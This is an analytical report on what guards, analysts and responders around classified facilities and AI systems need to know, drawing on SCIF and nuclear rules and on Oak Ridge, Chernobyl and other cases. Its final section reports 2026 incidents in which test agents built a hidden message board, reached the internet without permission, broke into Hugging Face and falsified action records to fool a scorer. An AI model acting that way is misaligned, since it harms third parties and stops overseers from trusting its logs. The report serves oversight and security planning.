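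After an alarm, the guards secure the SCIF as far as their written agreement allows and wait for someone who has been read in. That person must arrive within 60 minutes, or within another limit that the accrediting official has approved. They go inside, look for the cause and reset the alarm before the guards leave.

So the guards don't have to be read in. The alarm-response provisions don't set a clearance level for them either, although other rules or the local agreement may. An agreement with an outside response force must cover response times, what the guards do on arrival, whom to contact, and how long the guards must stay. A SCIF could meet these requirements even if its guards knew only that its contents were secret. The walls also limit what guards can overhear. A person outside an ordinary SCIF should hear loud speech only faintly and understand none of it, according to the National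 Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), an earlier version of the same document.

Some people who do guard work have much more access. According to the specifications, the best way to control a SCIF entrance is to have a read-in person there who recognizes everyone. While a SCIF is under construction, the accrediting official may also require guards with Top Secret clearances if the threat warrants it. Both provisions are meant to stop the wrong people from getting in or tampering with the building, not to address any danger the contents might pose.

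Firefighters and other emergency crews may enter without clearance. Staff escort them as far as is practical, and crew members who see something classified sign a statement about it afterwards, when feasible. This rightly puts lives ahead of secrecy. But the statement concerns information the crew might take away, and the provision does not require anyone to warn them about what they might encounter inside.

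### Guards at a contractor's site

A company that stores classified material for the government follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information*, which requires clearances mainly for people who can get at the material. If a government contractor runs the monitoring station, trained guards with Secret clearances must be available whenever the alarm is on. If a commercial alarm company runs it, guards need clearances only when they have both the means and the duty to enter the area or check the container, for instance because they hold the keys.

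An uncleared guard can therefore be first on the scene. If the alarm resets and he sees no damage, nobody has to go in. If the alarm won't reset and he sees damage, a cleared team must come, and he stays until the team relieves him. In exceptional cases the local police may monitor the alarm, and the officers watching the panel need no clearance.

This part of the regulation doesn't require anyone to tell these people what the material is. The same applies to some others who handle secrets. An approved overnight delivery firm can carry Secret packages within the United States, and its drivers need not be eligible to read them. An airport screener who wants to open a courier's package learns that it contains classified information and that he can't open it. These arrangements work because a sealed package is inert and the driver can do his job without knowing what is in it.

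A careful contractor could apply one provision of the regulation to AI. Contractors must have emergency procedures for safeguarding classified material, and these should be "adaptable to any type of emergency that may reasonably arise". A contractor could reasonably include the case of a model that starts attacking the network it runs on. But the stated purpose is to keep the classified material safe, so a contractor could also comply without considering whether the material might harm anything else.

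### Special access programmes and cover stories

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) replaced three older volumes. It provides for security training for people with access to the programme, so that training does not cover guards who have not been read in. The programme's facilities can follow the SCIF specifications. Where they do, the guards outside probably work much as they would at a SCIF, so their clearance would depend on the post and they would not generally need to be read in.

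A special access programme's own security officers know a great deal about it, because they review nominations for access, inspect the facility and write its procedures. A guard may not even know the programme's name. The department-wide classification guide protects programme nicknames and even facts about how many people are involved, so a guard's written instructions may have to leave them out.

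The manual also requires a consequence management plan for any protected capability used in tests or operations. The plan covers how to recover, rebuild or destroy the system after a loss or suspected loss, and it must consider scenarios and assign tasks. The requirement was presumably meant for events like aircraft crashes, since the plan must also deal with the release of video and images. A planner could apply it to a model found on machines where it doesn't belong. The plan would help only if the people likely to notice the model first knew what to report, and they may not be read in.

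People outside an unacknowledged programme can still see the locked door, the deliveries and the electricity use, and they will want an explanation. Staff can give them an uninformative one ("it's communications equipment, call this number with questions") or a false one, known as a cover story. In the mid-1990s, a supplement to the Pentagon's contractor security manual allowed unacknowledged programmes to use cover stories if they were believable, revealed nothing about the real work and were approved by the programme's security officer. These conditions didn't include a check on whether someone who believed the story could come to harm.

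Cover stories can be elaborate, as they were for the F-117 stealth aircraft. The Air Force flew it for years in Nevada before admitting in 1988 that it existed, and its pilots also flew an older jet, the A-7, to explain the unit's presence. In *Skunk Works*, the memoir of Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that built the F-117, an officer recalls fitting A-7s with old napalm canisters made to look like mysterious devices, with radiation warnings. When the jets visited other bases, air police surrounded the field and made ground crews lie face down until the jets had gone. The police were protecting people from a hazard that did not exist, though the deception did little harm beyond the indignity.

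A false explanation is much worse than an empty one. An analyst might be told that a rack of machines forecasts the weather when it actually runs a model that is good at breaking into computers. If she saw the rack trying to log in to neighbouring machines, she would assume that somebody had misconfigured the forecasting job. Had the explanation been empty, she would have known that she didn't know what the rack did, and she might have rung the number. If a programme must use a cover story near an AI system, the people who approve it should ask what someone who believes the story would do in an emergency.

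### Why nuclear guards know more

Guards at nuclear sites work from much fuller information. Part 73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations describes the attack that a licensed civilian site must be able to defeat, which regulators call the design basis threat. The public text describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may come in several groups and may have help from an employee. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact number of attackers and their weapons are in restricted documents. The Department of Energy, which guards the material for nuclear weapons, has its own classified version. Its sites base their protection on that version under the department's Order 473.1A.

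The guards train against this description. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team with laser weapons tries to reach its target while the real guards try to stop it. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires these exercises at least every three years at the most sensitive licensed sites.

Nuclear guards also know what category of material they are protecting. Regulators sort it by type and amount, and two kilograms of plutonium is enough to put a civilian site in Category I, which requires the strictest protection. Separately, safety law requires a licensed operator to tell any worker likely to receive more than one millisievert of radiation in a year about the material and the precautions to take. That is a fairly small dose, and the duty depends only on exposure, so it includes guards who are likely to exceed it.

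The two systems differ mainly because they protect different things. A SCIF protects information, and every guard who learns it could leak it. A plutonium store protects a metal, and knowing that it is plutonium would barely help a thief. Most of these sites are publicly known anyway. The guards also have different tasks. A SCIF response force can hold the door until someone authorized to see the information arrives, but a nuclear force may have to fight within minutes, so it has to know in advance what the attackers want and how bad it would be if they got it.

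Knowing the contents doesn't make guards good at their job. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the outside of the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The guards knew what was in it. But they had grown used to false alarms, and some of the cameras were out of order. (The SCIF specifications are strict on this point, allowing no more than one false alarm in 30 days for each section of the alarm system.)

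An advanced AI model resembles both assets. Its weights and training methods are secrets that a thief could use, which favours the SCIF approach. The nuclear approach also has a case, because the model's abilities may endanger people nearby, and the nuclear categories show that a guard can learn how serious a danger is without learning how to build a weapon. The nuclear comparison is limited, though, because the design basis threat describes people who come for the material, some of them perhaps employees. Nuclear guards have never had to plan for material that might help the attackers of its own accord.

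### When the protected system causes the incident

Under the 2010 standard, a SCIF's alarm must detect attempted or actual "unauthorized human entry". To test it, a person walks through the room at one step per second, four steps at a time, and the motion detectors must detect the person in at least three of every four trials. This is a sensible test for burglars, but it doesn't test for a model sending files out over the network.

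The same assumption appears in the planning. The specifications' account of threat analysis is about an adversary's capabilities, intentions and opportunity. For a SCIF in the United States, the emergency plan must deal with:

- fire, natural disaster and civil unrest
- failure of the alarm system
- letting emergency crews in
- protecting the occupants and the classified information
- evacuation and emergency destruction

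The list does not include equipment inside the SCIF doing something harmful. A security officer could add it, and all the occupants would then have to know the plan and drill it at least once a year. This requirement would not cover the guards outside, because they are not occupants.

These rules mostly cover buildings, and other rules cover computer security. The government also requires insider-threat programmes. Under the contractor regulation, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, contractors must appoint a senior official who sets up a programme and completes the required training. The regulation defines an insider as cleared personnel with authorised access. An AI agent with its own account has the access, but it isn't personnel. A contractor would be wise to monitor the agent anyway, but a programme built to that definition need not include it.

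An AI system can cause trouble in two ways that matter to security staff. It can act on networks, as in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during their developers' own tests. It can also talk to people, including the staff who are supposed to contain it.

The best recent evidence on the second comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, had hours of live practice and could win £1,000 bonuses. Hackenburg and colleagues traced this advantage to how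 quickly the AI systems could bring in large amounts of information.

In a follow-up, experts could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have said at key moments, but it still beat them. The coached experts could tie only with an AI that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length.

The study has limits as evidence about guards. It tested text conversations and draws lessons for political communication. A guard has written orders, can call a supervisor and can stop talking. The experts in the study were rival persuaders, so it did not test whether people can learn to resist persuasion. It also doesn't show that a model would try to talk its way past anyone without instructions to do so.

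Security staff already train to resist human con artists, but the study suggests that a current AI system could be more persuasive than the best con artists. Analysts and responders seem more exposed than gate guards because they spend much of their shift working in text. It would be unwise to rely on any of these staff to out-argue an AI. A safer approach is a rule that no message, however convincing, can replace a required approval from a known person over a separate channel. Staff are more likely to follow that rule if they know that a message might come from the system they are guarding.

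### What each job needs to know

The table lists five jobs involving a model on a classified network. For each job, it gives one decision the person may have to make quickly and the fact about the model that the decision depends on.

| Job | Decision | Fact it depends on | Do present rules supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate guard | Whether to admit someone who is not on the list because a message says to | Whether the model can send messages that appear to come from staff | No. The rules provide contacts and escort procedures, which help if he uses them |
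| Security analyst | Whether odd traffic from the model's machines is a fault or an attack | Whether the model can break into computers, and what its normal traffic looks like | Not automatically. Even with a clearance, she depends on someone agreeing that she needs to know |
| Incident responder | Whether to cut the machines off at once or watch them first to gather evidence | How fast the model can act, and which passwords and systems it can reach | Only if someone wrote it into an emergency or consequence plan and gave him the plan |
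| Data-centre technician | Whether to restart or reconnect a machine | Whether someone isolated it on purpose, and whether the model can issue work orders | No. An uncleared technician gets an escort, who may or may not know |
| Insider-threat officer | Whether an account's strange behaviour comes from a person or an AI agent | Which accounts belong to AI agents, and what they may do | No. The rules require a programme and training aimed at people |

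A rival could not learn how to build the model from any of these facts. Several of them cover only what the local administrators let the model do on this network, not its general abilities. The administrators could list these permissions in an afternoon.

For work on telephone and network equipment in a SCIF, the specifications call for escorts (fourth row) who are read in and "technically knowledgeable", because an escort who doesn't understand the work can't tell when it is going wrong. An escort could also watch a technician repair the machines a model runs on, if someone had briefed the escort on the model.

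None of the provisions described here requires anyone to brief security staff on what an AI system can do, though some agencies may do so under classified or internal rules. Each SCIF has its own standard operating procedure, which must cover security concerns particular to the programme or mission, and a conscientious security officer could include the model's hazards there. Everyone with unescorted access must know that procedure, but an analyst who monitors the network from another building might never see it.

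A private laboratory with no classified contract falls under none of these rules. Its difficulty may be finding someone able to write the briefing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want stricter compartments partly so that fewer people have complete knowledge, which makes sense as a protection against theft. But a company planning to tighten its compartments should have the security staff's briefing written first, while somebody still knows the whole system.

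## What happened when people near a hazard were not told of it

Official secrecy kept workers from learning what they were dealing with at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and at a secret air base in Nevada. At Chernobyl, the reactor's designers knew of a dangerous flaw and never properly explained it to the operators. In 2007, a crew from Minot Air Force Base flew nuclear missiles across the country believing the missiles were unarmed. No secrecy rule caused the mistake at Minot, so it is a useful comparison with the other three cases.

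### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, from ordinary uranium. Physicists designed the bomb at Los Alamos, and the Army wanted their knowledge to stay there. Richard Feynman was then a physicist in his twenties at Los Alamos. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he says that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them had no idea what they were doing.

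The people at Oak Ridge did not know that water makes it easier for uranium to start a chain reaction. When enough uranium-235 comes together, neutrons from one splitting atom split others and a chain reaction starts. The Army knew roughly how much a bomb would take, about 20 kilograms in Feynman's telling, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified uranium at once. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily, so a tank of uranium solution can start a chain reaction with much less material. The tank would not go off like a bomb, but the radiation could kill anyone nearby.

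The chemists and engineers who decided how to store the uranium needed to know this, as did the workers who moved it. They found out by luck, because Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong and Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going there to see why. The Army refused at first. At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and were astonished when he asked whether it wouldn't explode. The Army took their alarm as proof that "We shouldn't have let any information get to them!"

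Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much uranium the plant could safely keep together, and sent Feynman to deliver the results. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room, but not the stack on the other side of the wall.

A colonel at Oak Ridge wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman answered that nobody could obey the rules without understanding them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told. The colonel looked out of the window for five minutes, then let him explain.

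The simple remedies were to keep the boxes further apart and to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. More importantly, the engineers set up small groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. Feynman came back a few months later to check the blueprints for a new one and found that he couldn't read them. He pointed at a symbol he didn't recognise and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. He had found a flaw by accident. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he was absolutely right, because by then they knew enough to recognise the problem.

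Feynman, who liked a good story, told all this in a lecture some 30 years later. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* gives the same outline and places it at the Y-12 plant in 1944, but Explore Oak Ridge is a local promotional site and may be relying on him. The physics is sound, though he exaggerated a little. He said a hundredth as much uranium would be enough in water. The modern reference minimum is about 0.8 kilograms, a twenty-fifth of the Army's 20.

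The official record also suggests that the warning came in time. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000) lists no accidental chain reactions in a processing plant anywhere before 1953. Y-12 had one in 1958, when uranium solution ran into a drum, and it exposed eight workers to radiation. People at the plant had understood the hazard for years by then, so knowing about it did not guarantee safety.

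In 1944 the Army considered whether the Oak Ridge plant could have an accident and concluded, from the wrong figure, that it couldn't. The physicists who could have corrected the figure didn't know how the plant stored its uranium, because the same secrecy policy kept them away from the site.

### The shutdown system at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, an operator at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button. The first alarms for runaway power came three seconds later, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The explosion and the radiation killed about 30 plant workers and firefighters within months.

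The fullest official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also prints the findings of a Soviet commission. It describes a flaw in the reactor's control rods. The rods absorb neutrons, so lowering them into the core should slow the chain reaction. But most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when such a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced that water, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The shutdown system took 18 seconds to insert the rods fully, and for the first few seconds it could speed up the reaction in the bottom of the core.

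Physicists had measured this effect in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. The project's scientific managers warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In 1984 the chief designer's organisation told every plant with this type of reactor that it intended to limit the number of rods operators could raise completely. It never imposed the limit. The operating procedures stayed the same, and nobody explained the effect to the staff.

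The operators needed the explanation to understand a rule they already had, which was that they were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. They believed the rule was there to help them spread the power evenly through a very large reactor, but that was only part of the reason. Studies after the accident found that the shutdown system slowed the reaction strongly from the start with about 30 rods' worth in the core, but only weakly at first with about 15. With 7, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

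That night the staff were testing a turbine and struggling to keep the reactor's power up, so they raised far more rods than the rule allowed. They probably didn't know how far below the minimum of 15 they had gone, because the computer that calculated the figure was some 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do it. An operator who thinks a rule is for keeping the power even may well bend it to finish a test, but he would be much less likely to if he knew the emergency shutdown depended on it.

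How much difference this would have made is uncertain. The agency's advisers say nobody knows for sure what started the surge, though the rods were "probably" a decisive factor. They also fault the operators for changing the test plan on the spot. But they judge the operators much less harshly than they did in 1986, when they found plausible a Soviet account that put almost all the blame on the men in the control room. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted Valery Legasov, the leading Soviet expert, as saying that the designer's only guilt was that he "could not foresee the awkward and silly acts of the operators". Soviet experts first acknowledged the flaw in the rods in 1987.

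It is also unclear how much secrecy was to blame. The main cause given in the 1992 report is poor communication between designers, plants and regulators. The handling of a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type looks more like concealment. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, and the Soviet commission found that those in charge of running such reactors never learned the real causes. The ministry involved also built the country's nuclear weapons, so a habit of secrecy may well have contributed, but the report does not establish that.

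Within six weeks of the accident, the authorities had announced repairs. They limited how far the rods could rise and doubled the minimum from 15 to 30, and the plants later got a system that inserts rods in 2.5 seconds. These were mostly engineering changes. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison over the accident, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that if a reactor can explode under conditions its operators can't avoid, the only answer is to forbid its use. Explaining the danger to them, he wrote, would only tell them why they died. He had a strong motive to blame the designers, but he was right that warning operators is a poor substitute for repairing the reactor.

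### Sick workers at a secret air base

For years the government would not admit that the Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51, existed. Former workers said that the base had burned hazardous waste in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and that the fumes had given them breathing trouble, rashes and cancers, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

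The workers, and presumably their doctors, wanted to know what was in the smoke. An ordinary American employer today would have to tell workers about the hazardous chemicals they handle. In 1994 the workers and some of their widows brought two suits under the federal law on hazardous waste, one against the Air Force and the other against the Environmental Protection Agency. They asked the courts to make the Air Force list its hazardous waste, to make the agency inspect the site, and to have the results published, all of which the law already required. They did not ask for compensation for their illnesses.

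The Air Force handed over almost nothing. In February 1995 its secretary, Sheila Widnall, invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep military secrets out of court. She listed ten categories of secret information about the base, including "capabilities" and "security sensitive environmental data." The trial judge accepted that the workers' need for the information was compelling, but no need, however compelling, overrides the privilege once a court is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The workers lost because they had to prove that there was hazardous waste at the base, and the privilege covered any evidence that would have shown whether there was.

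The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the result in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). It accepted the government's "mosaic" argument, the same reasoning that lets officials classify a compilation of harmless-looking facts. That reasoning can apply to information about a hazard, because a chemist who knew what was in the soot might be able to work out what a secret aircraft was coated with. The workers argued that the Air Force was using the privilege to hide environmental crimes, but the judges found that they didn't need to decide whether it was. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1998, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998).

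The workers' suits led the Environmental Protection Agency to inspect the base between December 1994 and March 1995 and to sign an agreement with the Air Force on future compliance. Nevada officials with the right clearances could read the inspection report. The trial judge held that the law required the agency to publish it unless the President granted an exemption, so President Clinton granted one in September 1995. One appeals judge, Wallace Tashima, agreed with ruling against the workers but thought that only such an exemption should keep this kind of information secret, because the President must renew it every year and report it to Congress. The other two judges allowed a department head to keep the information secret without yearly renewal or a report to Congress.

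Groom Lake is weaker evidence of harm than Oak Ridge or Chernobyl, because no court ever found that the smoke existed or that it had made anyone ill. But it is the only one of these cases in which the people at risk asked directly for the facts about a hazard and the government formally refused. Cleared inspectors examined the site, but the people who had worked there learned nothing from the inspection.

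### Live missiles at Minot

In August 2007 the Air Force was moving old cruise missiles from Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale, Louisiana. A B-52 bomber was to carry twelve unarmed missiles, six on a pylon under each wing. On August 29 a crew at Minot fetched and loaded a pylon whose missiles still had their nuclear warheads.

At Minot, nobody knew that some of the missiles were live, although a sheet of paper on the pylon showed which ones were, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. Four groups were supposed to check the missiles before the flight, and none caught the error. An officer on the bomber's crew had the last chance to catch it but inspected only one of the two pylons, the one with the harmless missiles.

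The guards probably needed the information most, because nuclear weapons require much heavier protection than ordinary aircraft. The bomber stood at Minot overnight under routine security, then flew to Louisiana the next day and sat for hours before ground staff noticed what it was carrying. For about a day and a half, six nuclear warheads had only the protection the Air Force gives to unarmed missiles. Nobody was hurt, and there was no attempt to steal the warheads.

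The Defense Science Board (2007), which advises the Pentagon, investigated the underlying causes and made 16 recommendations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, Larry Welch, the retired general who led the inquiry, told senators that nuclear inspections had narrowed over the years until they no longer showed whether a unit was ready to do its job. The Air Force rewrote its handling procedures. Its civilian head and its top general both resigned in June 2008, after this incident and a second nuclear mishap. The Air Force later put its nuclear bombers and missiles under a single command.

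Better access to information would have done very little to prevent this mistake, and an organisation with no need-to-know rules could still make it. The handlers and the crew were all allowed to know which missiles were live, and they could have found out by walking round the aircraft with a torch. They had stopped looking because they had done the job so often without trouble.

### Experiments on divided information

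At Oak Ridge, the Army and the physicists each held part of the answer. Psychologists have studied small versions of this problem since *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). In that experiment, groups of four students read profiles of three candidates for student president, written so that one was clearly the best, and then chose among them. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In the other groups, every student read about his weaknesses but only about some of his strengths. The members of these groups still had all the facts between them and could talk as much as they liked, but only about 18% of the groups chose him.

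*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of group decision-making, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Members of the divided groups talked more about facts they all had than about facts only one of them had. These groups did better when more of the unshared facts were mentioned, and the number mentioned mattered more than the share of the discussion spent on them. Groups that met in person did no better than groups that typed messages.

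The factor of eight partly reflects how researchers design the task. They distribute the facts so that the ones everybody has point to the wrong answer. Dividing the facts should do much less damage when each person's share gives a roughly correct picture. Most of the participants were also students with little at stake, rather than professionals who had worked together for years.

Still, the analyst who mistakes a model's attack for a software fault could easily be in this position. Everyone in her operations room sees the same misleading traffic, while the researcher who knows what the model can do is in another building and hasn't seen the traffic. The students in the experiments were free to say what they knew, but the researcher may not be, and the analyst may not know the researcher exists. The experiments did not test people under a secrecy rule, but such a rule would be unlikely to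 help.

### The cases that leave no record

A defender of strict secrecy could fairly object that people remember Oak Ridge and Chernobyl because something went wrong, or nearly did. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most did not know what they were making, and the great majority seem to have come to no harm from not knowing.

Some people who weren't told of the hazard did their jobs very well. The machines that separated uranium at Y-12 needed constant adjustment, and the operators were mostly young women who knew only which way to turn the knobs when a needle moved. Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer in charge at Oak Ridge, recalled in *The Road to Trinity* (1987) that the operators beat a team of scientists in a production race. This counts against Feynman's claim that people can't follow rules they don't understand. They probably can, as long as the work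 goes as expected and nothing tempts them to break the rules. The operators at Chernobyl had to choose between following a rule and finishing their test, and they misjudged the danger of breaking the rule.

These cases can't show how often withholding information about a hazard leads to harm, or even whether it usually does, because the record could be missing evidence for either side. Historians would have nothing to find if uninformed guards protected a secret programme for 20 years without incident, or if someone was injured and the injury was kept secret. The complaints from Groom Lake became public only because the workers sued.

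Wartime secrecy also had benefits. The news of Hiroshima astonished Germany's physicists. George Koval, who monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, was a Soviet agent, so a security officer can't assume that safety staff are harmless.

Whether the Army should have told Oak Ridge about slow neutrons also depends on how much secrecy it lost. Feynman explained them at one meeting, to managers, engineers and officers whom the Army already trusted with the plant. The colonel hesitated because some of the explanation was bomb physics, but Feynman's listeners didn't need the bomb's design and he had no reason to give it to them. That small loss of secrecy let them keep their plant safe.

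Secrecy can also slow down the work it protects. At Los Alamos, Feynman took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without having been told what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, and they then finished nine in three months. They had also begun to run several problems at once, so the explanation alone doesn't account for the ninefold increase in speed. Feynman thought they invented such improvements because they finally understood what they were doing.

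### How much of this carries over to AI

Oak Ridge should worry anyone who decides what the security staff of an AI system need to know. The Army sincerely believed the plant was safe, and that belief was reasonable given the facts it had. An official who draws up the access list for a model may know how it performed in tests but not that the machines beside it hold an administrator's password, while the security staff may know about the password but nothing about the tests. Each could then honestly report that there was no particular danger.

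Uranium was an easier problem in one respect, because it always behaves the same way and the rules for spacing the boxes stayed correct once the physicists had worked them out. Nobody can predict what an AI model will do with anything like that confidence, and the next version may have new abilities. A rule given without its reason is therefore likely to go out of date sooner, and the people following it won't be able to tell when it has. This favours Feynman's approach over the colonel's. Because models are hard to predict, the developers may also not know about a hazard themselves, in which case they can't warn anyone.

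The cases are less informative about security staff. The chemists at Oak Ridge, the operators at Chernobyl and the workers at Groom Lake were all handling or running the thing that endangered them. The guards at Minot are the closest match to an analyst watching a network, but secrecy was not the reason they didn't know about the hazard. General training on nuclear weapons would not have told them which aircraft was carrying some. The same mistake could happen with AI if someone replaced a weak model with a much stronger one and left the old name on the machine. An analyst could be well briefed on the strong model and still not know she was looking at it. She would need an accurate label that somebody had checked.

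Segrè discovered the danger at Oak Ridge because he went there to fix a measurement problem and happened to pass the right container. A company could arrange such a visit on purpose. Before a new model goes live, someone who has tested it could spend a shift in the security operations room, watching which alerts the analysts close and asking why. She would not have to reveal any secrets to notice that they were about to dismiss something the model could do.

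## What security staff knew in three AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehaving more than six weeks earlier. In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal, and the agency that ran the portal did not find out until September. In October, WIRED reported that a contractor's AI agent had spent about two months on a Pentagon network. Accenture, the contractor, rejects the allegations.

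In each incident, if WIRED's sources are right, people responsible for a system's security lacked a fact they needed. Secrecy is only one possible reason. Someone may have withheld the fact, by choice or because a rule forbade sharing it. Someone may have known it but failed to escalate it to a person with the authority to act. Or nobody may have known it because nobody was monitoring the system. An organisation that gets the reason wrong will probably fix the wrong thing. For example, letting more staff see restricted information won't help if nobody reads the system's alerts.

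### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face break-in in an August 2026 technical report. The agents in the report were models that did long computer tasks on their own. Some were in training, and others were taking tests such as ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and, for many tasks, off the internet. But they shared Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and in May they began leaving notes for one another there, which grew into an improvised message board.

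| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first note, asking for a missing file | No sign that anyone noticed |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and learn of the board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
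| 4–6 July | Artifactory crashes under the agents' activity | Responders find a serious compromise and repair it; the leaders of detection and response are unaware of the board and its significance |
| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume; within a day, agents are back on the internet and have a new board | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No sign that anyone noticed |
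| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion; OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data is affected | Staff do not yet connect the intrusion with their agents |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raises another alert | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and start shutting the tests down |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |

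Two of these entries are vaguer than they look. OpenAI dates the first sighting only to "around the same time" as 26 May, and doesn't identify the team or say whom the team told. The entry for 4–6 July is based on a statement that the board and its importance "were not apparent" to the leaders. That could mean nobody told them, or that somebody did and the point got lost among the details of a broken server.

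The gap in the leaders' knowledge probably affected the repair. They had evidence that an intruder had taken control of the crashed service, so their teams rebuilt it, blocked the known flaw and reported the flaw to the manufacturer. That was a competent response to a compromised server, but the agents had been cooperating for weeks, and repairing one flaw didn't stop them from looking for another. Before letting the tests resume, leaders who knew about the board might have asked whether the agents would build a new one.

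The response of the on-call staff on 27 June is harder to explain, because they knew about the board. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A test of hacking skill produces suspicious traffic by design, so they may have been reassured when they traced the alert to ExploitGym. They may also not have known that another team had seen agents get onto the internet a month before. Knowing that would have made the board look much more serious. The case suggests that telling security staff about a hazard may not be enough, since these staff had found an important part of it themselves.

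Nobody can be sure that stopping the run would have prevented the break-in. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than the company did. OpenAI conceded only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others, which is closer to the evidence.

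### What Hugging Face and the outside investigators knew

Hugging Face's responders could see the intrusion but not its source. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's account refers to Hugging Face detecting "an attacker", but doesn't record whether the responders suspected a person, a criminal group or an AI. Nothing in the account suggests that they voiced any suspicion of OpenAI when it got in touch on 17 July.

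They could still do a good deal without knowing. Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July and replaced stolen credentials, but it couldn't call the one company able to switch the attacker off.

The two companies worked it out on 20 July by comparing what they had found. OpenAI asked about the credentials it had found, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response. Hugging Face said its investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Each had part of the answer, as the Army and the physicists did at Oak Ridge. But neither company had a secrecy rule that kept them from talking, and they hadn't compared findings earlier because they had no reason to.

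METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

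According to METR, the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat on the test and they were inclined to help their peers. Many wanted to doctor the records of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, this was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

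A person who opened the right transcript could have read the plan in fairly plain English, but the right transcript was hard to find. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and had to rely on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. A night-shift analyst could not have read the transcripts unaided.

The two accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether responders could trust the logs. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of some action, all in small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The statements may refer to different runs or records. Incident responders work mainly from logs, so OpenAI should clarify this.

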